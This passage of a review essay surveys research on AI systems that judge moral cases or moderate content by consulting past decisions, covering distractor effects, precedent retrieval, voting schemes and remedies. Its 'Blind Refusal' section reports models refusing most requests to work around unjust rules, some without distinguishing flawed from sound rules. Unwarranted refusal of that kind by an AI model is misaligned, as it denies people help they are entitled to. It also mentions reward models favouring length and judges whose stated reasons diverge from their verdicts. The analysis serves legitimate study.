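Irrelevant material placed before a case can also affect a model's judgment. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, mildly emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. After unpleasant stories, Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the moral option in clear-cut cases fell by more than 30% on average. Qwen3-4B became more likely to call other people's everyday actions wrong. GPT-4.1's judgments of other people did not change significantly. Precedents about scandals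 are also unpleasant stories, so they might make a small model judge more harshly, even in cases that don't resemble them.

More recent models appear to handle irrelevant material well. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, a later study from Kilov's group, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. The models then repeated the task with irrelevant details added to the case, or with one of Shaw and colleagues' stories or an unrelated chat placed before it. The number of features often changed, but the average similarity between the two lists, measured with embeddings, was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A model with half a billion parameters fell to about the level of unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

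A model could pass that test and still make the errors in A and B. Two lists about the same hospital would probably be more alike than lists about a hospital and a football club, even if one left out the patient's consent. Embeddings may also rate "the patient agreed" and "the patient did not agree" as similar. The study acknowledges that a model giving the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable.

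### Noticing a reason and acting on it

The philosopher Seth Lazar gives the most favourable assessment, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. He co-wrote both studies from Kilov's group, including the one in which several models did worse than people. Based on the newer results, he wrote in 2026 that sensitivity to moral features in short texts "basically seems solved", and that reasoning well about a single case is either solved or solvable. He concedes that the test may not be hard enough, and that whoever reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already made most of the decisions about what matters. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

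Lazar is less satisfied with how models' judgements fit together across cases. His group wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, with each step containing more of whatever made the first statement good or bad. The models compared every step with 30 other statements. If a model was coherent, its preference should have strengthened or weakened steadily along the ladder. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test, compared with 10% for a model without the later stages of training. Coherence matters for an AI judge that uses precedents because it has to treat many cases consistently.

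Models can also recognise a relevant feature without acting on it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations to help people get around rules that didn't deserve obedience, for instance because the rules were unjust or an employer had applied them retroactively. The models refused 75.4% of these requests and helped with the other 24.6%, but they discussed the problem with the rule in 57.5% of all cases. At least 32.9% of requests therefore received an answer that discussed the problem but gave no help.

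According to Lazar, the GPT models refused almost as often when a rule was flawed as when it was sound, while Grok helped in many cases of both kinds. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two noticeably better. He blames refusal training rather than a lack of ability. However, a model can refuse to help without condemning the person who asks, and it may refuse because it can't check the person's story. GPT-5.4 also judged which answers had engaged with the flaw.

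A comparison across studies suggests a similar gap between the features models list and the choices they make. GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus produced stable lists of moral features, but in Libert and colleagues' scenarios rewording moved their choices by up to 97, 86 and 55 points. The cases and tasks differed, so this doesn't prove that the models identified the right features but weighed them inconsistently. A researcher could test that by asking a judge to list the features and give a verdict for each of many rewordings of case A. If the judge always lists the patient's request but condemns the nurse in only some rewordings, it identifies the request but weighs it inconsistently.

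## What happens when moderation systems decide by past decisions?

Of the settings tested so far, content moderation is the closest to moral judgment by precedent. Social media platforms have written rules and many decided cases, and several recent systems consult those cases to decide on new posts. Tests of these systems count an answer as right if it matches what moderators or annotators decided. Those decisions are not quite moral verdicts, since a post can break a community's rules without being morally wrong. But like a moral judge, a system has to work out which past cases are relevant, so it can misapply a precedent or miss one.

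### Case law grounding

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a three-step procedure with both people and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

1. **Retrieval:** a program converts each text to an embedding and finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Selection:** the judge reads each retrieved case with its decision and marks it as a precedent or as not applying.
3. **Decision:** each precedent that the judge kept counts as one vote for its own past decision, and the most common decision wins. The closest precedent breaks a tie.

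One task was to decide whether moderators should keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate how toxic a post is, from 1 to 5, as a particular group of people would rate it. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the procedure was than the same kind of judge using written guidelines.

| Group | Gain with GPT-4 Turbo | Gain with people |
|---|---|---|
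| Comments in r/Games | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| Comments in r/Coronavirus | 23.9 | 23.3 |
| Toxicity, for people who have seen toxic posts but not been targets | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Toxicity, for people who have also been targets | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| Comments in r/AmItheAsshole | 10.6 (not significant) | 3.3 (not significant) |

Chen and Zhang suggest that the moderators of r/AmItheAsshole tolerate most ambiguous comments, so there is less for precedents to clarify. The task there was to moderate comments, not to decide who was at fault in a dispute. Some samples were very small, such as the single batch of ten comments that the human result for r/Coronavirus comes from.

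After reading the precedents, the people in the study also gave their own verdicts, which they could base on anything they liked. In four of the five groups, these free verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on guidelines. The gain appeared only when the vote was binding. The procedure may therefore work largely because neighbouring comments tend to have received the same decision, so its success is weak evidence that the judges reasoned well by analogy.

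A judge could reject a misleading precedent at the selection step. Under Chen and Zhang's definition, a past case doesn't apply if a critical distinction defeats the argument for its decision, so P1 wouldn't apply to case A. But under the prompt for GPT-4 Turbo, a past decision is relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one. P1 and case A have some similarities, so a judge that followed this prompt literally would keep P1.

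The tie-breaking rule can also apply a precedent that the judge has rejected. If the judge rejects every retrieved case, the procedure treats them all as tied and copies the decision of the one closest in wording. Suppose a judge rejects P1 for case A because of the patient's request, and rejects the other three because they are too different. P1 is the closest in wording, so the procedure copies its verdict of "wrong", even though the judge correctly saw that P1 doesn't apply.

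Retrieval depends on the assumption that cases with similar embeddings are relevant to each other. Chen and Zhang defend this assumption by arguing that the text of a case contains all its facts. But the text also contains the setting, vocabulary and tone, and the distance between two embeddings reflects all of these together. When only one or three cases were retrieved, accuracy was unpredictable, and Chen and Zhang suspect that the closest cases were sometimes similar without being very relevant. Retrieving more cases makes it more likely that at least one is relevant, but it also gives the judge more irrelevant cases to reject.

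### When the nearest examples do harm

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares written policy with past decisions on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. In one condition, models saw a written policy of about 3,000 words. In the other, they saw short definitions of nine kinds of violation, ten examples of each kind and ten harmless posts. The researchers chose the examples in three ways: at random, by how typical they were of their label, or by how close they were to the post under review.

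They scored the models by precision $P$, the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, and recall $R$, the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with typical examples, while Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. These scores are imprecise because only about 25 of the 1,000 random posts broke the rules.

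Across ten models, the rate of false alarms on random posts was highest with the closest examples, at 28.7%, compared with 17.2% with random examples and 13.6% with typical ones. False alarms for rudeness more than doubled, from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with the closest ones. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the closest examples lead several models to match superficial words or images. Gemini was much less affected, with 4 to 23 false alarms in each condition.

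Another possible explanation is how the team built the prompts. The ten harmless examples came from the accounts of verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies. If someone jokes crudely about a bad day at work, the closest rule-breaking examples may be crude posts about work, while the harmless examples are press releases. No example shows acceptable crude language, and choosing closer violations makes this gap more misleading.

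*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports the opposite result on nearly the same posts. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev and Laya, two models built for fast decisions that read text and return only a choice, a probability or a score. They replaced images with written descriptions and, for each post, gave the models the five most similar posts that had already been decided, whatever their labels. Jev's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7%. About 70% of the posts in the pool were safe, so the examples for a harmless post could include other harmless posts. This result fits the explanation that a lack of harmless examples caused the false alarms in the other study, but doesn't prove it, because the two studies also used different models and formats.

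### Letting the precedents vote

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, removed the judge from the final decision altogether. Their system, built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, finds the 16 closest cases in a library of 40,000 and counts their labels. Each case $i$ in the library has its own threshold $\tau_i$, and it votes only if its similarity $s_i$ to the new post reaches that threshold. The number of votes for label $\ell$ is

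$$n_\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{16}\mathbb{1}[y_i=\ell]\;\mathbb{1}[s_i\geq\tau_i]$$

where $y_i$ is the label of case $i$ and each bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The label with the most votes wins. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human moderator, which is safer than copying the closest case.

The researchers set higher thresholds for cases whose problem is only implicit, to avoid flagging harmless posts that resemble them. P1 would be such a case, since it never mentions consent. But no threshold can let a precedent vote on a less similar case while excluding a more similar one. Suppose P1 should apply to the house-sitter who reads a diary but not to case A, yet its similarity is 0.60 to the house-sitter and 0.85 to case A. A threshold of 0.90 stops P1 from voting on either case, and a threshold of 0.55 lets it vote on both.

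To address this, CaseLaw uses a separate model called NoteCap to extract each post's suspicious passages, main claim, topic and type of expression. The system then embeds and compares these extracts instead of the posts. Lu and colleagues tested the change on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts, using the same embedding model throughout. The system classified 66.7% of the posts correctly when it compared the original text, 73.5% when it compared summaries and 86.6% when it compared NoteCap's extracts. This is good evidence that similarity between raw texts is a poor guide to relevance, at least for posts like these.

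CaseLaw needs no retraining when the policy changes, but NoteCap was already trained on 100,000 annotated posts to select which passages to extract. A moral version would need similar annotations, and its designers would have to decide what to include in them. An extractor that looks for suspicious passages might keep "opens a patient's medical record" and omit "at the patient's request", unless the summary of the main claim included it.

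Extraction by general-purpose models was also unstable. When three such models each processed every post five times, the set of five closest cases changed for 8% to 23% of posts, depending on the model and whether the posts were safe. A judge could therefore reach a different verdict on the same post because it retrieved different precedents.

Voting also has the weakness that it counts every case equally, however well it fits. Suppose the cases closest to A include fifteen hospital scandals and one case in which a nurse checked a dose at a patient's request. If all sixteen reach their thresholds, the scandals win by fifteen votes to one, although the nurse's case is by far the best precedent. The selection step in Chen and Zhang's procedure could prevent this if the judge rejects the scandals.

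### What average accuracy hides

The Bluesky posts provide a rough test of how often look-alikes break the rules. For each of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated, Majumdar and colleagues searched 40 million others for the most similar one that Bluesky had left alone. Annotators judged that 34.6% of these matches broke the rules and that the rest, about 654 posts, did not.

The published precision and recall are enough to work out how many of these harmless look-alikes each model flagged. If $h$ is the share of posts that break the rules, here 0.346, then

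$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{h}{1-h}\times R\times\frac{1-P}{P}$$

The table compares the full policy with typical examples.

| Model | F1 with policy | F1 with examples | Harmless look-alikes flagged with policy | Harmless look-alikes flagged with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.84 | 12% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 16% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.79 | 0.76 | 18% | 30% |

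With examples, Gemma 4 caught more of the posts that broke the rules, which raised its F1 score slightly, but its errors on harmless posts that resembled violations increased by more than a third. A developer who saw only the F1 score would conclude that the examples helped slightly.

The comparison is limited because the prompts with examples left out the detailed policy, which could account for some of the errors. The look-alikes also resemble moderated posts in general, and may not resemble the examples in the prompt. But a closer look at Gemma 4 supports the same conclusion. Of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, the model called 27 safe when given the full policy and unsafe when given examples. Human annotators agreed with the "safe" verdict on 22 of them, and many of those posts contained only mild insults or political argument.

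Results from Reddit show a similar imbalance. Mazzoni and Failla used pairs of comments from the same discussion, one that broke a rule and one that complied with it. They gave Jev every rule of the community, then added five precedents without changing the possible answers. In the six largest communities, the share of comments for which Jev gave exactly the right answer rose from 52.7% to 65.1%. The entire gain came from comments that broke a rule, where the share rose from 37.1% to 62.3%. For comments that complied, it went from 68.3% to 67.8%. Precedents therefore did not help on average with the compliant comments, which probably resemble the violations in topic because they come from the same discussions.

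Precedents also help less with rules that have few of them. On a wider set of communities, Mazzoni and Failla sorted the rules into 27 groups and reported how often the retrieved precedents included the rule that the comment had broken. In the six groups where this happened more than 40% of the time, adding precedents raised Jev's accuracy by an average of 5.5 percentage points. In the 15 groups where it happened less than 25% of the time, the average gain was 1.2 points. Accuracy on rules about sexual or otherwise sensitive material fell from 58% to 54%, while overall accuracy rose from 52.0% to 56.4%. That fall is only two comments out of 50, so it could be chance, but even a real decline of that size would not be noticeable in the overall figure.

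Lu and colleagues varied the library of past cases. When all labels were equally common, the system found 76.6% of the posts with the label it handled worst. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, it found only 51.4%. The F1 score averaged over all labels fell less, from 83.8% to 69.3%. Filling three quarters of the library with near-duplicates lowered the average F1 score by about as much, to 69.5%.

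A single measure can improve while the judge gets worse. On a set of offensive and ordinary posts, five precedents raised Laya's F1 score from 57.3% to 59.3%. But Laya then called 97.4% of the posts offensive, up from 60.8%, and its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 43.3%. The probability that it scored a randomly chosen offensive post higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one fell from 60% to about 52%, barely better than chance.

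### A change of policy as a test

Lu and colleagues also tested what happens when similar posts have to be treated differently. Moderators had assigned one of four risk levels to each of the 50,000 posts in the dataset, which concern hostility between men and women. The researchers then added exemptions, such as one for factual complaints about one person that don't generalise to a whole sex. The exemptions changed the labels of 20% of the posts but not their wording, so two posts with similar vocabulary can have different labels if only one is exempt.

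After moderators' new labels replaced the old ones in the library, CaseLaw's recall, averaged over the four levels, fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%. These averages combine changed and unchanged posts, but one can roughly separate them. Assume that the four levels are equally common, that 20% of the test posts changed, and that the system did as well as before on the rest. If $c$ is its accuracy on the changed posts, then

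$$0.8\times 83.9+0.2\,c=82.8$$

so $c$ is about 78%. On these assumptions, the system handled most of the exemptions correctly, which is encouraging. It suggests that a library can teach fine distinctions if it is large, carefully labelled and searched by relevant content. The result comes from a library of 40,000 cases, however. With 1,000 cases, the average F1 score under otherwise similar conditions was 64.0%, compared with 83.8% for the full library, and 1,000 moral cases would already be a large collection.

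### Judges that barely respond to guidance

The same calculation gives a different answer for Class-RAG, an earlier system that Lu and colleagues used for comparison. It also retrieves examples, but a fine-tuned language model makes the decision. Class-RAG's average recall fell from 78.6% to 66.1% after the policy change, which implies an accuracy of about 16% on the changed posts. A system that kept applying the old policy would probably score about the same. If Class-RAG's library contained the new labels, the fine-tuned model must have largely overridden them.

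Majumdar and colleagues found similar rigidity in Llama Guard 4, a version of Llama 4 that Meta fine-tuned to detect its own list of harms. When they gave it Bluesky's policy instead, its F1 score on random posts rose from 0.14 to 0.24, but ordinary Llama 4 scored 0.44 with the same policy. Of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, Llama Guard flagged 48% under Meta's list and 55% under Bluesky's policy, while annotators judged that 84% broke the rules. It often failed to flag targeted insults that the policy in its prompt clearly covered.

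On a test of Facebook's hate-speech rules, precedents had almost no effect on whether Laya flagged a sentence. It flagged every sentence when it had no precedents and nearly every sentence when it had them. Precedents did change which rule it named, and the share of violations for which it named the right one rose from 10.4% to 25.4%.

The meaning of the labels may partly explain why a model keeps to its existing view. In the same test, Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev five precedents without the written policy and replaced the rule names with arbitrary codes. Jev then correctly judged whether a sentence broke a rule in 83.3% of cases, compared with 78.2% when given the names. Gao and Gao's finding that label words influence a model separately from its examples would fit this result.

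A rigid judge would never apply P1, so it could not misapply it. It might therefore do well on look-alike cases, but it would be useless wherever its own opinion was mistaken. Making it more responsive to precedents would solve that problem but also leave it open to being misled by them.

### Direct evidence on moral judges

None of these four studies tests a moral judge or varies surface and relevant resemblance independently, as the four-cell design requires. They therefore can't show how often a moral judge would condemn the nurse in case A because of P1.

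Mazzoni and Failla's experiment on the Bluesky posts comes closest to supplying the missing comparison. They ran every post with and without precedents, which they retrieved from a pool containing both the moderated posts and their unmoderated neighbours. A harmless look-alike may well have had the moderated post it resembles among its five precedents. The published results only give figures for all the posts together. Precedents reduced the share of unsafe posts that Jev missed from 27% to 16%, and raised its false alarms on safe posts from about 11% to 12%. Reporting the harmless look-alikes separately would show whether the additional false alarms fell mainly on them. That would still test only moderation, and annotators would first have to identify which features made each moderated post a violation.

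## What helps a judge attend to the features that matter?

If a judge condemns the nurse in case A because of P1, the judge's developer can change the precedents, how the judge compares them with a new case, or the answers the judge is allowed to give. Researchers have tested versions of all three remedies, though mostly on tasks other than moral judgment.

### Contrasting cases

P1 to P4 lack a medical case with consent and a non-medical case without it, so a developer could add one of each.

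| New precedent | Medical record? | Consent? | Verdict | "Medical means wrong" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5: A surgeon publishes a medical record with the patient's permission. | Yes | Yes | Acceptable | Wrong |
| P6: A landlord reads a tenant's private letters without the tenant's permission. | No | No | Wrong | Acceptable |

The rule "medical means wrong" now fits only four of the six verdicts, while "no consent means wrong" fits all six. The rule "ten words means wrong" also fails, because P5 has ten words and P6 has eleven.

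However, a rule about jobs still fits these cases, because the nurses, clerks and landlords do wrong and the teachers, coaches and surgeons don't. Refuting it takes a minimal pair, such as P1 and a version in which the celebrity has given the nurse permission. A language model can write such versions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), which concerns whether one sentence follows from another, prompts a model to edit the first sentence as little as possible so that the answer changes. The same request for P1 might produce a version in which the nurse opens the record "at the celebrity's request to check a dose". That changes both consent and motive, so a person should check each pair for extra changes.

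The best evidence for contrasting pairs comes from training. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop reward models from favouring answers for their length or formatting. They used a language model to identify the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite answers to be better or worse in one of them. They kept the pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about, and added them to the training data. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on its safety questions by up to 13.2%. The method doesn't require developers to list the misleading features in advance, which is useful when they don't know which ones a model will learn.

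A rewrite can still accidentally change a misleading feature such as length, since clearer answers are often longer. The team therefore also paired answers with an unrelated question and labelled each pair of answers a tie. Neither answer helps with that question, so the reward model learns not to reward length alone. The equivalent for moral precedents would be pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the coach's sport, and have the same verdict.

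These experiments changed the model's weights, and contrasting cases may have less effect in a prompt. Contrasting cases can also make a model worse. Qiu and colleagues found that a small model given only edited examples did worse on ordinary sentences. P1 to P6 avoid this by keeping the ordinary cases.

Balancing the verdicts in a set of examples seems to matter little when the questions are easy. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 five solved examples before each short moral scenario. Its accuracy was 95.2% when the examples had mixed verdicts, and about one percentage point lower when all five had the same verdict. But GPT-4.1 could probably have answered most of the questions correctly without examples, so this doesn't show how a one-sided set of precedents affects a judge that depends on them.

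### Reasons attached to verdicts

A stated reason can partly replace a contrasting case. If P1 reads "Wrong, because the celebrity had not agreed", the judge no longer has to infer the lack of consent from "out of curiosity". The reason also indicates when P1 stops applying.

*Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of precedents that include written reasons in image moderation. Each precedent contains an image, a caption, a verdict, the reason for it and the relevant policy. Only 16 images were available for each of 11 policies. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.58 when its prompt listed all the policies, and 0.73 when a search program supplied relevant precedents. Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 0.57 to 0.69.

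Most of that gain may come from something other than the reasons. In a separate comparison with the open model LLaVA, precedents with both a reason and a policy definition raised the F1 score by 0.170. Without the reason the gain was 0.154, and without the definition it was 0.150. No version left out both, so the comparison doesn't show how well a verdict alone would work. A definition such as "drug use, theft, vandalism" already explains much of the verdict on a picture of drugs. P1 to P4 come with no such explanation, so a reason might help a moral judge more. In training experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, misconduct fell much further when the examples included ethical reasoning, which supports that guess.

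The source of the reasons matters too. LLaVA wrote its own reasons, and the team kept one only if the model's verdict matched the human label. When the verdict didn't match, the model criticised and rewrote its caption of the image, then tried again. This saves people from writing the reasons, but a correct verdict can come with a bad reason. A model might explain P1 by writing that medical records are private, which would teach the topic rule more firmly than P1 does alone.

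If people write the reasons, they may find it harder to agree on those reasons than on the verdicts. Modest reasons of the kind Sunstein describes, such as "the celebrity had not agreed", should make agreement easier.

### Listing features before comparing cases

Another remedy is to make the judge describe the new case before it sees any precedents:

1. The judge reads the new case alone and lists the facts that count for or against the act.
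2. It lists the facts of each precedent in the same way.
3. It states the distinctions and decides which precedents apply, if any.

The developer should run the first step as a separate request to the model. If P1 is already in the prompt, the judge may describe A in P1's terms, as "a nurse opening a medical record".

For A, the judge would list three features: the information is sensitive, the patient asked the nurse to look, and the purpose is the patient's treatment. P1 shares only the sensitivity, so the judge sets it aside. The judge also sets aside P2, because its patient agreed to nothing. In P3, a teacher reads out an essay with the pupil's permission, so the person concerned agreed, as in A. A medical record is more sensitive than an essay, which weakens the match, but the patient chose who would look at it. The judge could therefore follow P3, or answer more cautiously that no precedent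 applies.

Some indirect evidence supports this procedure. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested found every distinction when the prompt listed the factors, so comparing cases seems easier than identifying the factors. Lu and colleagues' moderation system did much better when it compared extracts of relevant content rather than whole posts. Neither result shows that a judge will list the right factors for a moral case.

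A developer could supply a fixed list of features instead, which would make verdicts easier to compare. But a judge filling in a form that covers only sensitivity, consent, motive and benefit would clear a nurse who opens a record at the request of a patient too confused to know what he is asking, because the patient apparently consented and the form has no place for his confusion. The features or values a judge is told to start from can also change its verdicts. One of the prompts that Thomas and colleagues tested made Claude Sonnet 4 reason from stated values. When the team replaced conformity with self-direction as the guiding value, accuracy on Reddit disputes fell from 60.7% to 54.1%.

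An open question at the end of the form, such as "What else would change the verdict?", might lead the judge to consider the patient's confusion, but it could also reintroduce the nurse's job title. To catch that, the developer can change only the listed fact and ask for the verdict again.

The easiest remedy to try is a plain warning in the judge's prompt. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes the sentence "Topical overlap alone is not support" in a prompt for a judge that checks whether legal texts support an answer. A moral judge's prompt could likewise say that a shared setting or job is no reason to follow a precedent. But Si and colleagues found that instructions often failed to override a model's strong preference for one rule, so a developer shouldn't rely on the warning alone.

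### Reasoning in writing

Written reasoning lets a judge compare motives and consent before it reaches a verdict. Sourati and colleagues tested written reasoning on the ARN stories, using worked examples that first stated each story's message, such as "no pain, no gain", and then chose the match. The GPT models improved by up to 30 percentage points on far analogies, much more than with examples that gave only the answer. But on near analogies, models did worse with the worked examples than with no examples. Sourati and colleagues suggest that models already solve near analogies by surface similarity, so the extra steps don't help. A judge prompted this way might get better at applying P1 to the house-sitter who reads a diary and slightly worse at applying it to another prying nurse.

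Reasoning also helped models weigh differences between legal cases. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3 was much better at judging which distinctions matter when it reasoned first, but it used about 15,700 tokens per item to find all the significant ones. At that rate, the 182,831 comparisons in *Constitutional AI* would take nearly 2.9 billion tokens. Using more tokens doesn't guarantee better answers, since GPT-5 judged the role of a single distinction more accurately than Qwen3 while using a third as many.

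The results on moral questions are less impressive. Thomas and colleagues compared ten kinds of prompt on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows the four models' average accuracy with six of the prompts. The last column gives accuracy on 200 scenarios with one small edit each. Half of the edits should change the verdict, such as putting sugar instead of shampoo in someone's coffee.

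| Prompt | Short scenarios | Reddit disputes | Edited scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 92.2% | 47.3% | 92.4% |
| Question with step-by-step reasoning | 91.5% | 46.8% | 92.4% |
| Five examples | 93.1% | 54.2% | 92.5% |
| Five examples with reasoning | 92.7% | 58.9% | 91.4% |
| A role to adopt, no examples | 91.8% | 55.7% | 91.6% |
| Thought experiments | 82.3% | 28.9% | 80.4% |

Examples clearly helped with the Reddit disputes, which have five possible verdicts, and reasoning helped further. But the examples came from the same collection as the test questions, so they may have taught the models the forum's habits. Giving the model a role worked about as well as five plain examples, which suggests that much of the improvement doesn't require comparing cases. On the edited scenarios, examples made almost no difference, with or without reasoning, but the models were already right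 more than 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

The thought-experiment prompt made models work through counterfactual versions of a case before deciding. It did worst in every column, although the team ran it on fewer questions and tried only one template. Asking a judge to imagine its own contrasting cases may therefore work less well than giving it decided ones.

A judge's written reasons may also have little to do with its verdict. In some of its errors on ARN, GPT-4 gave a correct explanation and then made the wrong choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* tests for this mismatch in moral dilemmas, using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. A language model assigned 86% of the answers to the top two stages, where only about 20% of people's reasoning falls. The stated reasons and the chosen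 actions usually matched (Cramér's V of 0.61), but in some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, high-stage reasons often accompanied more conventional choices. The mismatch was smallest in two large models trained to reason.

That mismatch can be coherent, since a person can keep an ordinary promise out of respect for a universal principle. A match doesn't prove much, because a model can choose a verdict first and then write reasons to fit it. A better test is to change the supposed reason and check whether the verdict changes.

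*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether models' verdicts change when the legal authority changes. In one experiment, six open models decided whether the facts of human-rights cases violated the right to private life, and then whether the same facts violated the ban on torture. The models named the right article in at least 80% of their answers, but the verdict changed between the two questions in only 31% to 59% of cases. Some of those changes may be instability, because rewording the question without changing the article altered 14% to 23% of verdicts in the five models tested. Each model saw only 30 cases, and an unchanged verdict can be correct because the facts may violate both articles or neither. Still, a judge that writes "P1 applies" may not have relied on P1. Its developer can check by removing P1 and seeing whether the verdict changes.

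### When no precedent fits

Letting a judge answer that no precedent applies helps only if it gives that answer when none does. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested this on passages in which a US court cites an earlier case. The model had to pick what the earlier case decided from five similarly worded options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is right, and made it the correct answer in 1,670 of 5,314 items by replacing the true decision with a similar one from another case.

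| Model | Picked a decision when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on 10,000 answered items | 38.1% | 7.2% |

Most models chose a look-alike over "none", even though the prompt offered that option. The untrained Qwen3-8B chose "none" for most items whether or not that was right, so the middle column alone makes it seem the most careful. A developer therefore needs both rates. The generative models ran at low reasoning settings or had none, so a stronger judge that can reason at more length might do better.

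A second model can catch some of the errors. Gemini alone picked a wrong decision in 18.4% of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a cheap decision model agreed, and sent the rest to a person, the figure fell to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, in which a right option was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong answer costs $k$ times as much as an unnecessary review, the second model is worth using when

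$$9.4k+12.7<18.4k+3.0$$

which means when $k$ is above about 1.1. A wrong label from an AI judge becomes training data for another model, so $k$ is probably well above that. But about half of the wrong answers survived, and two judges that both go by topic will agree that the nurse in A did wrong.

A simpler safeguard is to use a precedent only if its similarity to the new case meets a threshold. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, a threshold of 0.8 raised the F1 score by 0.170, while always using the nearest precedent raised it by 0.112. A threshold helps when nothing in the collection resembles the new case, but it doesn't help with A, because P1 closely resembles A and still doesn't apply.

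When the judge finds that no precedent applies, it can fall back on the written principles if they are clear enough to decide the case. Otherwise, it can abstain, and the developer can leave the case out of the training data. But abstentions may cluster. If the judge abstains on every medical case with consent, the new model will train on a set with the same coverage gap as P1 to P4. The developer should therefore count abstentions by type of case.

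Asking a person is slower and more expensive, but the answer can fill a gap in the precedents. If reviewers agree that the nurse in A did nothing wrong, the developer can add A to the precedents along with the reviewers' reason, and will then need a new test case to replace A.
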